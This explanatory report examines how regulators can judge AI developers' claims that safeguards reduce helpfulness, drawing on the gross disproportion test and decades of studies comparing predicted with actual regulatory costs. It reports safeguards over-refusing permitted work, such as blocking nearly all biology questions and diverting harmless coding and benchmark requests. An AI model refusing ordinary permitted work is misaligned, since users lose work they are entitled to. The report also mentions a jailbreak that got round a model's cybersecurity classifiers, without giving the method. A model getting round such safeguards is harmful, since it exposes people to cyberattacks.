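# Predicted and actual costs of safety rules, and how to judge AI developers' claims about lost helpfulness

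## What a cost claim is and why a safety decision can turn on it

Governments that regulate dangerous products and workplaces usually weigh a safety measure against its cost, and the firm that would have to pay usually supplies the cost figure. The same now happens with artificial intelligence. A regulator asks an AI developer for a safeguard, such as safety training, restricted access, or a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers). The developer replies that the safeguard would make the product much less useful. Someone then has to decide how much to believe this claim, often with only the developer's own figures.

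On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers to stop people using its hacking skills for attacks. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its newest models, and then imposed export controls. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, but objected that the jailbreak was narrow. It said that if governments applied the same standard for recalls across the industry, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

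Less than three weeks later Anthropic had a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reported that in exchange Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious use of its models, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models.

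Anthropic's warning about halted deployments was an ex ante estimate, a cost that someone predicts before a rule or safeguard takes effect. Anthropic gave no number with it. No government applied that standard to the whole industry, so nobody will find out whether the warning was right. The extra flagging of harmless coding requests is an ex post cost, one that appears once the measure is in place. Anthropic could count it, but its announcement included no figure.

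Even an ex post cost is an estimate, because a cost is the difference between two situations and only one of them occurs. The other is the baseline, which is what would have happened, or how the system would have performed, without the measure. Once a factory has fitted a filter, nobody can observe the same factory in the same year without one. AI developers can observe part of their baseline. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version for a small group of trusted organisations with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so Anthropic can put the same prompts to both. But it can't observe the customers who would have signed up if the safeguards had been looser. The choice of baseline also changes the estimate considerably. If the baseline is Mythos 5, the June classifier's cost seems to include the cost of the safeguards Fable 5 launched with, but if the baseline is Fable 5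 as it stood on 9 June, it includes only what the classifier added.

### The gross disproportion test

British law has an old and fairly strict rule about how high a cost must be to excuse a firm from acting. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a widow sued after a section of underground roadway collapsed and killed her husband. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. CASCAIDr's case note *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 made a mine owner liable for failing to secure the roof and sides of every such road, unless the owner could prove that doing so was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith took those words to require a computation weighing the risk against the sacrifice involved in averting it, "whether in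 money, time or trouble". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, still bases its guidance on that passage. Under the resulting gross disproportion test, a duty holder (the firm or person legally obliged to control a risk) must take a safety measure unless it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure removes.

Lost performance may count as sacrifice, as in HSE's example of a new guard that makes a machine run less efficiently. An AI developer under the same rule could argue that a classifier makes its model worse at debugging code. HSE accepts only costs that are necessary and sufficient for the measure, subtracts any benefit the firm gains from it, and ignores whether the particular firm can afford it. Its usual baseline is the present situation, so in the Fable 5 case the smaller of the two differences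 would count.

Courts developed this test for mines and factories. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), draws on the same principle for the most advanced AI. Ordinary risk assessment multiplies probability by severity. According to the paper, the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so a model with even a negligible chance of causing one would seem to pose an infinite risk. Letting developers stop reducing risk when the cost becomes grossly disproportionate is meant to help, but it does so only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite risk.

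### What an inflated claim does to the test

HSE reduces the test to a ratio. Let B be the money value of the harm that a measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. The disproportion factor, D, is how many times B the cost may reach before the duty holder can refuse. Refusal is open only if

C > D × B.

HSE has no formula for setting D, but its divisions have used rules of thumb: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The benefit of eliminating this risk is £9,283, which is small because an explosion is so unlikely. With a factor of 10, the firm might have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate it.

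Now suppose the duty holder's figure is too high. Its inflation ratio, k, is the claimed cost divided by the realized cost. The regulator sees kC where the truth is C, and the refusal goes through whenever kC > D × B. Divide both sides by k and the condition becomes

C > (D/k) × B.

So an inflated claim has exactly the effect of a lower disproportion factor. The rule has D on paper and D/k in practice.

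Take a safeguard that would prevent £10 million of harm, with a factor of 3. The developer can refuse it only if it costs more than £30 million. The true cost is £20 million, so the developer must adopt it. But the developer claims £40 million, the regulator believes the claim, and the refusal stands. Here is the same safeguard under other degrees of exaggeration:

| Inflation ratio (k) | Effective factor (D/k) | True cost above which the developer can refuse |
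|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | £30 million |
| 2 | 1.5 | £15 million |
| 3 | 1 | £10 million |
| 4 | 0.75 | £7.5 million |

At a ratio of 3, the test no longer favours safety and simply compares cost with benefit. At higher ratios, a developer can refuse some safeguards whose benefits exceed their costs. At a ratio of 4, for example, it can refuse a safeguard that actually costs £8 million and prevents £10 million of harm.

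Doubling the cost figure changes the outcome only when the true cost lies between £15 million and £30 million. If the safeguard truly costs £5 million, a doubled claim of £10 million is still far below the £30 million limit. If it truly costs £35 million, the developer could have refused it honestly. The regulator therefore needs to know only whether the true cost is above or below £30 million. If the £40 million claim is inflated by a ratio of 4/3 (the break-even ratio), the true cost is exactly at the limit.

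HSE also has a rule for close results. Some inputs to these calculations are uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. When they are, a cost that exceeds the limit set by the disproportion factor by less than that uncertainty is not compelling evidence against the measure, unless the firm has already used the extreme value. The £40 million claim is four times the benefit, which is a third over the limit of three times. With inputs that uncertain, an HSE inspector would have grounds to send it back even without suspecting exaggeration. The inspector should also check the benefit estimate, because halving it raises the ratio of cost to benefit as much as doubling the cost estimate.

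### Three alignment taxes

The extra cost of making an AI system safe or aligned (so that it does what people intend) is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* points out that the word "tax" is a little misleading, because the cost includes developers' time, extra computing and weaker performance as well as money. Jan Leike, who then led a safety team at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

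A performance tax is a loss in what the system can do. Someone asks a chatbot to explain a blood test and gets a vaguer answer than the model could have given. Leike's own example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious restrictions got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and more people took them up, although Leike adds that the products differed in other ways too. Leike also suggests a unit for this tax: the extra computing that the safer model needs, at the time of use, to get back to its old performance. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the computing doubles and the tax is 100 percent. (Leike's second example has a slip in it. For a model that needs four answers on one task in ten, Leike gives 40 percent, but the extra is three answers on a tenth of the tasks,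 so 30 percent.)

A development tax is the expense of building a safeguard, such as researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model that learned from such ratings to follow instructions. Anthropic took on a development tax before the Fable 5 launch, when it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

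The third kind, the time-to-deployment tax, is the time it takes to make a trained model safe enough to release. Leike put it at about nine months for GPT-3. Later models needed about three months because OpenAI could reuse much of the data and code.

A developer can often accept one of these taxes to avoid another. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it did not yet have a classifier that could tell a student's question from a weapon-maker's. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by "weeks or months", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company avoided that delay by temporarily giving biology users a less helpful model. In August it introduced a more precise classifier, which in its own testing cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 percent. An accurate June measurement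 of the performance tax on biology would therefore have been much too high by mid-August.

Most arguments about AI safeguards concern the helpfulness cost, which is the part of the alignment tax that users feel: wrong refusals, weaker answers, delay or lost functions. Much of it comes from false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or diverts. Fable 5 mostly uses a fallback, sending flagged requests to an older, less capable Claude model instead of refusing them. This makes false positives less harmful, but they still affect users who chose Fable 5 because the older model could not do the job. Some developers and researchers claim a negative alignment tax, meaning that a safeguard makes the system more capable or useful.

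### Why so much rests on the developer's figure

The developer holds the data on lost helpfulness. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Only Anthropic has the session records behind that number, and an average over all users reveals little about any one group. For a biologist in June, the share must have been far higher. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the older model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, since benchmark prompts differ from ordinary sessions. Some testers also held back their private test questions because of Anthropic's new policy on keeping customers'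 data. A regulator who wanted to know how much less helpful the safeguards made Fable 5 for professional programmers, for example, would have had to ask Anthropic.

The developer also has a stake in the answer. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. A developer therefore has a reason to resist a safeguard that doesn't bind its rivals, even if the cost is modest. The sums at stake can be very large. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing shortly before the June order, and Kahn reports that a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion.

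That interest can push the figure down as well as up. A company wants the cost of its safeguards to look small when it is selling a product, and the cost of a rule to look large when it is fighting one. Anthropic was selling a product on 9 June, when it gave the figure of less than 5 percent, and fighting a rule on 12 June, when it warned of a halt to all new deployments. The two statements were about different things and may both be true, but a regulator ought to know which of these interests a developer had when it produced a number.

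When a developer is resisting a rule, the regulator may apply a discount, which is a reduction to the claimed cost on the ground that such claims tend to be too high, as firms' predictions in other industries often have been. But the regulator can't discount a claim that a model will be "much less useful", or a warning that deployments will stop, because neither gives an amount to reduce. The regulator therefore first has to get the developer to state its loss as a quantity that someone else could later check.

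## What studies comparing predicted and actual costs found

Discounting the developer's claim makes sense only if similar claims have usually been too high. AI safeguards are too recent for us to know whether they have, but environmental and workplace safety rules have a longer history, and economists have been checking their predicted costs since about 1980. For each rule, they compare the cost predicted beforehand (ex ante) with the actual cost afterward (ex post). Surveys of these comparisons count how many predictions were too high, too low or about right.

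Some predictions came from industry (the firms that would have to pay and their trade associations), and others came from the government agency that wrote the rule. Industry's predictions were nearly always too high, often by a factor of two or more. Agencies' predictions were too high more often than too low, but the margin is smaller, shrinks when examined more closely, and may not be evidence of bias.

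### Industry's predictions

The oldest survey, published in 1980 by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, covered five rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued in the 1970s. It compared industry's and EPA's forecasts of capital spending with what firms actually spent. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, a review of ten such surveys, reports that industry's forecast was too high for four of the five rules and EPA's for three. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, report that EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 percent below reported spending to 156 percent above it, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. They question the comparison because it relied partly on census data that did not separate the cost of one rule from another.

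The most quoted result on industry comes from *Falling Prices* (Hodges, 1997), a briefing paper for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. The paper examined twelve environmental and workplace safety rules from the 1970s to the 1990s. According to Simpson, all twelve predicted costs were higher than the later cost, and eleven were more than double. Errors that large would more than halve the effective disproportion factor.

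Harrington and colleagues found three faults with the version of Hodges's count that Hodges and Eban Goodstein published in The American Prospect. Only some of the predictions came from industry. Some of the "actual" costs were later predictions. And Goodstein and Hodges did not account for the baseline, so they may have credited a rule with changes that would have happened anyway, or failed to credit it with changes it caused. Goodstein and Hodges themselves limited the finding to rules that reduce emissions. They wrote that predictions of the cost of cleaning up existing pollution had been too low.

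Two surveys from 2002 found that predicted costs tended to be too high, though Simpson gives no exact counts for either. Bailey and colleagues, at the Stockholm Environment Institute, found that the figures industry presented while negotiating over new rules were consistently higher than the actual costs. Anderson and Sherwood compared predicted and actual price rises for six American rules on fuel quality and eleven on vehicle emissions. Most predictions were too high, and industry's were further off than EPA's.

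The surveys by Anderson and Sherwood and by Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett are the best evidence that industry predicts costs less accurately than agencies do, because both surveys compared industry and agency predictions for the same rules. Hodges's twelve cases can't establish this, since the surveys of agencies looked at different rules and some rules are harder to cost than others. On the same rules, the gap remains but is much smaller than Hodges's figures suggest. In Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett's survey, it was four out of five against three out of five.

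### Agencies' predictions

In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress, reviewed eight rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces. Simpson says that OSHA's prediction was too high in every case where the office had numbers, but in Simpson's own data a rule on the sterilising gas ethylene oxide cost about $25 million, slightly more than the $24 million OSHA expected. Harrington and colleagues reused the six cases that had estimates from both before and after the rule, and classed four predictions as too high, one as about right and one as too low.

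Their own survey, which most later work builds on, covers 25 rules: ten from EPA, eight from OSHA, four from California and three from other countries. They left out industry's predictions because firms may exaggerate for strategic reasons.

They called a prediction accurate if the later cost fell within the agency's own stated error range, or within 25 percent of its single best figure. By the second test, a prediction of £100 million is accurate if the rule ends up costing between £75 million and £125 million. Most later surveys used the same band or a very similar one. The band is fairly generous, because it allows an inflation ratio of up to 1.33. The £40 million claim in the earlier example had that same break-even ratio, so a prediction can count as accurate in these surveys and still be inflated enough to affect a decision.

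Harrington and colleagues also separated unit cost from total cost. Unit cost is the cost per plant, per vehicle or per ton of pollution removed, and total cost is that figure times the number of units. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. If the 100 plants spend only $100,000 each, both estimates were double the actual cost. If 150 plants spend $200,000 each, the unit estimate was right, but the total estimate was too low because the actual total is $30 million. If 200 plants spend $100,000 each, the total estimate was right only because the errors in unit cost and number of plants cancel out.

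The distinction matters because a mistake about the number of units usually affects the benefit too. Suppose only 50 plants turn out to need the equipment. The total cost is half what the agency predicted, but so is the pollution removed, and the ratio of cost to benefit hasn't changed. A regulator who lowered the cost estimate to allow for this kind of error, but not the benefit estimate, would make the measure look better than it is.

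The counts from this survey vary between versions, and people often quote them without saying which version they used. The abstract of the 1999 paper lists cost estimates as too high for 12 of 25 rules and too low for 6, apparently referring to total cost. But the paper's results table lists total cost estimates as too high for 12 rules, too low for 2, accurate for 5 and impossible to judge for 6. The abstract's 6 seems to come from the table's row for unit cost, where estimates were too high for 12 rules, too low for 6 and accurate for 7. The journal version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, covers 28 rules, with total cost estimates too high for 14 and too low for 3. Simpson summarises that version as 15 too high, 3 too low and 11 accurate, which adds up to 29 rules.

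In every version, overestimates of total cost far outnumber underestimates. For unit cost, the result depends on who made the prediction. An appendix to the 1999 paper classifies each rule, and of the predictions for the 18 EPA and OSHA rules, six were too high, six too low and six accurate. The surplus of unit cost overestimates comes entirely from the seven Californian and foreign rules, where six predictions were too high. For four of the twelve rules whose total cost was overestimated, compliance was very different from what the agency had assumed. Some of those four were cheap partly because firms did not do everything the rule required.

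Agencies' estimates of total cost also seem to have improved. They were too high for all five federal rules from before 1981. For the eleven later federal rules that Harrington and colleagues could judge, five estimates were too high, two were too low and four were accurate.

The *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (OMB 2005) produced the most even result. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal rules, listed 47 rules from 1975 to 1996 for which an agency had published an estimate beforehand and academics or officials had published one several years later. Simpson counted 40 rules whose predicted and actual costs could be compared, with predictions too high for 16, too low for 12 and accurate for 12.

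Part of the difference between OMB and Harrington and colleagues comes from how they classified the same rules. Both lists include OSHA's rules on coke ovens and on lead, and EPA's ban on the weedkiller dinoseb as it affected peanut farmers. In all three cases, Harrington and colleagues judged the predicted unit cost too low and the predicted total too high, whereas OMB recorded the predicted cost as too low. If OMB had used the total in those cases, it would have counted 19 predictions as too high, 9 as too low and 12 as accurate. OMB's sample is also rather odd, since 13 of its 18 EPA rules ban or restrict pesticides.

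Simpson also gives figures from two 2006 surveys of European rules. MacLeod and colleagues examined eight British rules and found five predictions too high, two too low and one about right. Oosterhuis and colleagues had figures for five European Union directives. Four predictions were at least double the actual cost, and the fifth was roughly right. They also reported on the Dutch national environmental plan of 1988, where predictions were much more accurate. Five of its eight parts cost less than predicted, but only one prediction was at least double the actual cost, and the predicted total of about €12 billion was 13 percent too high. Oosterhuis and colleagues attributed this accuracy to good Dutch statistics.

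Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, collected nine new case studies with 34 comparisons and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits slightly. Only 12 of the comparisons are about costs. Ten of those predictions were too high, two were too low and none was accurate, but nine of the ten overestimates come from two studies. Five are from a study of efficiency standards for household appliances, and four are from a study of a loan fund for sewage treatment, counted once for each of four states. In the other studies, one cost prediction was too high and two were too low. The remaining 22 comparisons concern benefits or effectiveness, with 10 predictions too high, 6 too low and 6 accurate.

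Reviewers with stricter standards have reached fewer conclusions. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) accepted only peer-reviewed studies published since 2000 and found 28, covering 13 EPA rules. They could judge EPA's estimate of total cost for only three rules. The estimate was probably too high for two of them and about right for the third, a programme of tradable permits for sulphur dioxide. EPA had predicted a wide range for that programme, $700 million to $1.5 billion a year, and the actual cost was near the bottom of it, at $700 million to $900 million. Eight rules had some evidence on unit cost. EPA's predictions were probably too high for four of these and probably too low for two, and the evidence was unclear for the other two. Market prices suggested that EPA's predictions were too low for two further rules, both on motor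 fuel. Fraas and colleagues drew no general conclusion about whether EPA tends to predict costs that are too high or too low.

EPA economists reviewed five of the agency's rules from between 1995 and 2005. They sought only enough evidence to say whether actual costs were probably higher or lower than predicted, and EPA (2014) stated that the purpose was "NOT to estimate ex post costs reliably".

The table compares the surveys. Where a cell has three numbers, they are the counts of predictions that were too high, about right and too low, in that order.

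| Survey | Rules with a cost comparison | Industry's predictions | Agencies' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, 1980 | 5 | 4 of 5 too high | 3 of 5 too high |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | 6 | not tested | 4, 1, 1 (as classed by Harrington and colleagues) |
| Hodges, 1997 | 12 | 12 of 12 too high, 11 by more than double (some predictions not industry's) | not tested separately |
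| Harrington and colleagues, 1999, total cost | 25 | left out | 12, 5, 2 (6 unclear) |
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999, unit cost | 25 | left out | 12, 7, 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000, total cost | 28 | left out | 14 too high, 3 too low |
| Bailey and colleagues, 2002 | no count given | consistently too high | not tested |
| Anderson and Sherwood, 2002 | 17 | mostly too high, further off than EPA's | mostly too high |
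| OMB, 2005 | 40 | not tested | 16, 12, 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | 8 | not tested | 5, 1, 2 |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2006 | 5 | not tested | 4, 1, 0 |
| Morgenstern, 2018 | 12 comparisons | not tested | 10, 0, 2 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021, total cost | 3 of 13 | not tested | 2, 1, 0 |

### Could unbiased predictions produce these counts?

In almost every row, the agencies overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them. Simpson, then an economist at EPA, argues that this does not prove bias, though many readers have thought it does. A prediction is unbiased if it equals the average of all possible costs, weighted by their probabilities, and such a prediction can still be too high most of the time.

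This happens when costs are skewed, so that most rules cost somewhat less than the average and a few cost far more. Total cost is one uncertain number (the unit cost) multiplied by another (the number of units), and multiplying uncertain numbers tends to produce this shape. Simpson's example uses two numbers that are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their product is ¼ on average. But the probability that the product is less than ¼ is

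¼ × (1 + ln 4) ≈ 0.60.

Someone who predicted ¼ every time would be right on average but too high about 60 percent of the time. Simpson gives two more reasons to expect skew. In a standard economic model of the profit a firm loses under a pollution limit, 59 percent of simulated outcomes fall below the average. And firms may usually comply cheaply, but occasionally find no cheap way to do so and pay an enormous amount.

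Skew of this size could easily explain OMB's count. Of the 28 predictions that OMB found inaccurate, 16 were too high, which is 57 percent. It is less comfortable with the journal version of Harrington and colleagues, where 14 of 17 were too high. If each had a 60 percent chance of being too high, independently of the others, a result at least that lopsided would turn up about one time in 20. For Hodges's twelve out of twelve, the chance is about one in 460. So skew may be enough to explain the agencies' record, or most of it, but it can't explain industry's. (Neither calculation allows for the way the researchers picked their cases.)

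Simpson's other target is the average inflation ratio. Suppose an agency predicts that a rule will cost 100, and the true cost will be either 50 or 150 with equal probability. The expected cost is 100, so the prediction is unbiased. If the rule costs 50, the inflation ratio is 2. If it costs 150, the ratio is 0.67. The average ratio is

½ × 100/50 + ½ × 100/150 = 1.33.

This is an example of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. When the actual cost is the denominator, a cost 50 lower than expected raises the ratio more than a cost 50 higher reduces it. So the average ratio is above 1 even when nobody has exaggerated, and it can be very large if a few rules cost almost nothing. A regulator who divided the next prediction of 100 by the average ratio of 1.33 would get 75, which is 25 too low. The regulator can avoid this problem by averaging the ratio of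 actual to predicted cost instead. Here those ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, and their average is 1.

The choice of summary measure makes a large difference in real data. Simpson found 18 programmes and rules with usable figures for both predicted and actual total cost. The average ratio of predicted to actual cost is 1.9, but the median is only 1.09, and the sum of the predictions is 17 percent above the sum of the actual costs. Much of the gap between the average and the median comes from OSHA's lead rule, which the agency expected to cost $224 million and which cost about $20 million. Without that rule, the average falls to 1.4.

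Simpson then ran a test that avoids both problems, by fitting a straight line to the 18 pairs:

actual cost = α + β × predicted cost + error.

If predictions are unbiased, α should be 0 and β should be 1, so that on average each extra million predicted goes with an extra million spent. Simpson estimated β at 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and α at close to zero, and so could not reject the hypothesis that the predictions were unbiased.

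With 18 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for β runs from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the test can't exclude an inflation ratio of 1.3. That is the ratio if β is 0.77, meaning firms would spend 77 cents for each extra dollar predicted.

The result also depends heavily on one data point. Eight of the 18 pairs are parts of the Dutch environmental plan, and they are much bigger than most of the others. The biggest, waste management, cost more than predicted. When the same line is fitted to the other 17 pairs, β drops to 0.71 with a standard error of 0.08, and the hypothesis of no bias is rejected. There is no particular reason to leave waste management out, but a test whose result changes when one pair is removed is not strong evidence for or against bias. Simpson warns that it would be "foolish to try to make too much" of the regression, and puts more weight on how inaccurate the predictions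 were, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to eleven times it.

None of the 18 predictions came from industry. Simpson excluded Hodges's cases for that reason, and found it unsurprising that industry's figures were inflated.

### How the researchers chose their cases

No survey used a random sample of rules. Researchers studied rules whose actual cost somebody had already worked out, and there are few of these. Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 experts for suggestions. Several were sure that good evidence existed for a particular rule, but the researchers looked for it and could not find it.

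The rules whose actual costs have been studied are not typical of regulation. Eight of the 25 in the 1999 survey used tradable permits, charges or similar incentives, which are a tiny share of all regulation. Agencies overestimated the cost of seven of those eight. Harrington and colleagues suggest that these rules are studied more often because market prices make their costs easier to measure, and because economists see them as their own idea and want to know how they perform. They admit that their sample may therefore contain too many overestimates. The studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed are similarly skewed. Eleven of the 28 are about the sulphur dioxide programme, because power plants have to report unusually detailed data.

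Morgenstern's project tried to avoid the problem by examining whole classes of rules, such as every limit on toxic air pollution under one section of the Clean Air Act, but the data were not good enough. The project instead invited proposals and chose among them largely for originality and scientific merit, which does not produce a representative sample.

All this could push the counts in either direction. Spectacular mistakes are more interesting to write about, which would make predictions look worse than they are. But Simpson points out that if a rule has good figures from both before and after it took effect, the agency may have analysed it more carefully than usual, which would make predictions look better.

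The surveys leave out rules that never took effect. If industry predicts a ruinous cost and the government drops the rule, nobody finds out what it would have cost. The most exaggerated predictions may be the most likely to get a rule dropped, so the surveys could well understate how inflated industry's figures are. Anthropic's warning that a strict recall standard would halt new deployments is one of these untested predictions.

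The surveys also share cases. Harrington and colleagues included all six cases from the Office of Technology Assessment, OMB took nine from Harrington and colleagues, and Simpson's regression uses seven of theirs. A table with thirteen rows therefore contains far fewer than thirteen independent findings, and adding up its columns would count some rules three times.

### What base rate to start from

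A reasonable starting assumption is that about half of agencies' predictions of total cost are more than 25 percent too high and perhaps a fifth are more than 25 percent too low. In the larger surveys, the share too high by that much ranges from 40 to 60 percent, and the share too low ranges from 10 to 30 percent. Predictions of unit cost for the EPA and OSHA rules show no bias in either direction. A regulator therefore has little reason to discount an estimate just because an agency made it, but should expect large errors in both directions.

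Industry's predictions call for more suspicion. Across the two surveys that give counts, 16 of 17 predictions were too high, and the two surveys without counts found the same pattern. A regulator might start by assuming a chance of about four in five that a cost predicted by a firm resisting a rule is too high. This is lower than 16 in 17 to allow for hand-picked cases and for the predictions in Hodges's sample that didn't come from industry. The size of the exaggeration is much less certain. Only Hodges's twelve cases suggest that predictions are typically more than twice the actual cost, and those cases have the most doubtful baselines.

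The surveys mostly counted what firms spent on buying and running equipment. Harrington and colleagues note that agencies' analyses did not count disrupted production, diverted management attention or slower innovation. A developer's estimate of how much less useful a classifier will make its model is closer to these omitted costs, so the record is a weaker guide to that estimate than to an estimate of what the classifier will cost to build and run.

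The base rate also covers only predictions by firms resisting a rule. None of these surveys tested figures that a company gave while launching a product, such as Anthropic's figure of less than 5 percent of sessions.

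## Why predictions miss, and when they miss low

Four in five is a reasonable starting guess about a firm resisting a rule, but a regulator usually also knows what the rule requires, how soon it takes effect and who estimated the cost. Past predictions went wrong for different reasons, which call for different corrections. If a firm overlooked a cheaper method, the regulator should lower the cost estimate and leave the benefit estimate unchanged. If someone counted too many polluting plants, the regulator should lower both. Some rules cost far more than predicted, and discounting those predictions would have made them less accurate.

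### Cheaper methods that nobody had costed

In 1974 OSHA limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, to one part per million. One consultant had told the agency that this limit was infeasible, and another expected it to cost $1 billion. According to Harrington and colleagues, the industry spent about a quarter of that. Within a year of the rule, manufacturers had a new process for stripping vinyl chloride out of the resin, which improved production and reduced exposure.

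Something similar happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and solvents. In 1986 the research organisation RAND estimated the cost of cutting their use. RAND did not expect the compound HFC-134a to replace CFC-12 in cooling equipment, because nobody could yet make it commercially. From 1991 most new American cars had HFC-134a in their air conditioners. RAND's estimates were too high for CFC-12 and for CFC-11, which foam makers also replaced with new compounds. The estimates were accurate for the solvent CFC-113, whose users relied less on new compounds and more on existing solvents and changes to their production processes.

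Analysts leave out inventions like these for an understandable reason. A regulator often has to show, sometimes in court, that firms can meet a limit, and the safest way is to estimate the cost of a technology that somebody already uses. Firms can then meet the limit however they like, and they will use that technology only if they find nothing cheaper. When EPA tightened the limit on arsenic in drinking water in 2001, iron-based filter materials were still in pilot trials, so the agency did not estimate their cost. Fraas and colleagues report that water suppliers then used them widely.

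The cheaper method doesn't have to be a new technology. In the 1970s, American regulators had an estimate that a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers took steps to avoid this and destroyed three animals.

Fraas and colleagues reviewed 13 rules and found an incorrect baseline in eight and a misjudgement about new technology in six. Innovation was therefore not the most common source of error, although it is the usual explanation for rules that cost less than predicted. Some economists go further and argue that innovation can leave firms better off than before (the Porter hypothesis).

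### Wrong baselines

OSHA's consultant on the 1972 asbestos rule greatly overestimated how much asbestos workers were breathing in, and so estimated about twice the true cost. The estimated cost per unit of reduction was accurate, but there was less asbestos to remove, so the rule also did less good than expected.

OSHA expected its 1978 cotton dust rule to cost textile manufacturers $280 million a year, but they spent about $83 million. OSHA had overestimated the number of plants and workers. The industry also modernised in the 1980s to compete with foreign producers, and controlled much of its dust in the process. Mills would have bought many of the new machines without the rule, so neither the spending on those machines nor the cleaner air they produced can be attributed to it. Similarly, if an AI developer would have built a classifier anyway, for example to reassure its business customers,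 the developer can't count it as a cost of regulation, nor can the regulator take credit for it.

### Paying less and getting less

The cost estimate for OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking, appears to be one of the most extreme overestimates on record. The agency's consultant expected three steel firms to spend about $91 million, at least 13 times the $5 million to $7 million they reported spending. But much of the difference arose because the firms did not fully comply with the rule, so a regulator who used this case to justify a large discount on predicted costs would be mistaking noncompliance for exaggeration.

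OSHA's lead rule has a similar flaw. The agency predicted $150 million of capital spending, but by 1994 the industry had spent only $20 million. OSHA expected smelters to install engineering controls to clean the air. Instead they relied mainly on hygiene and protective gear, which reduced workers' exposure but left lead in the air above the legal limit as late as 1994. OSHA had underestimated the unit cost of cleaning the air. Harrington and colleagues point out that such an underestimate can lead an agency to overestimate the total cost, because firms avoid the expensive method and use a cheaper, less effective one.

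Sometimes an estimate misses because the regulator changes the rule. Agencies often propose a strict version, expecting to soften it once firms object, and some officials defend this as a way to make an industry reveal its real costs. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of twelve rules in which the agency made cost-saving changes to every one while developing it. These changes can come days before publication, when it is too late to redo the economic analysis, so the published estimate is for an earlier version that never took effect. How often this happens is uncertain, because Harrington and colleagues knew of no formal study and relied on anecdotes.

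### Estimates that lean high

An agency may deliberately publish the most that a rule could cost. The EPA division that regulated industrial waste water routinely tried to give an upper limit. An upper limit protects the agency from embarrassment and lawsuits, and does little harm if the rule's benefits are much larger. Because the figure is a maximum rather than a forecast, comparing it with the actual cost will show an "overestimate" almost every time.

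An agency is also more likely to correct a cost estimate that is far too low, because the firms that will have to pay complain. Few people have a reason to object to one that is far too high. OSHA predicted that its formaldehyde rule would cost metal foundries $11.4 million a year, almost twice the actual $6 million, because it overlooked a substitute that was already available. Harrington and colleagues think somebody would have caught the mistake if it had made the estimate too low.

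Firms can overestimate costs honestly, because finding the cheapest way to comply takes months of work and few companies will pay for that before they know whether the rule will pass. An engineer estimating the cost of a proposed rule looks up the price of standard equipment instead.

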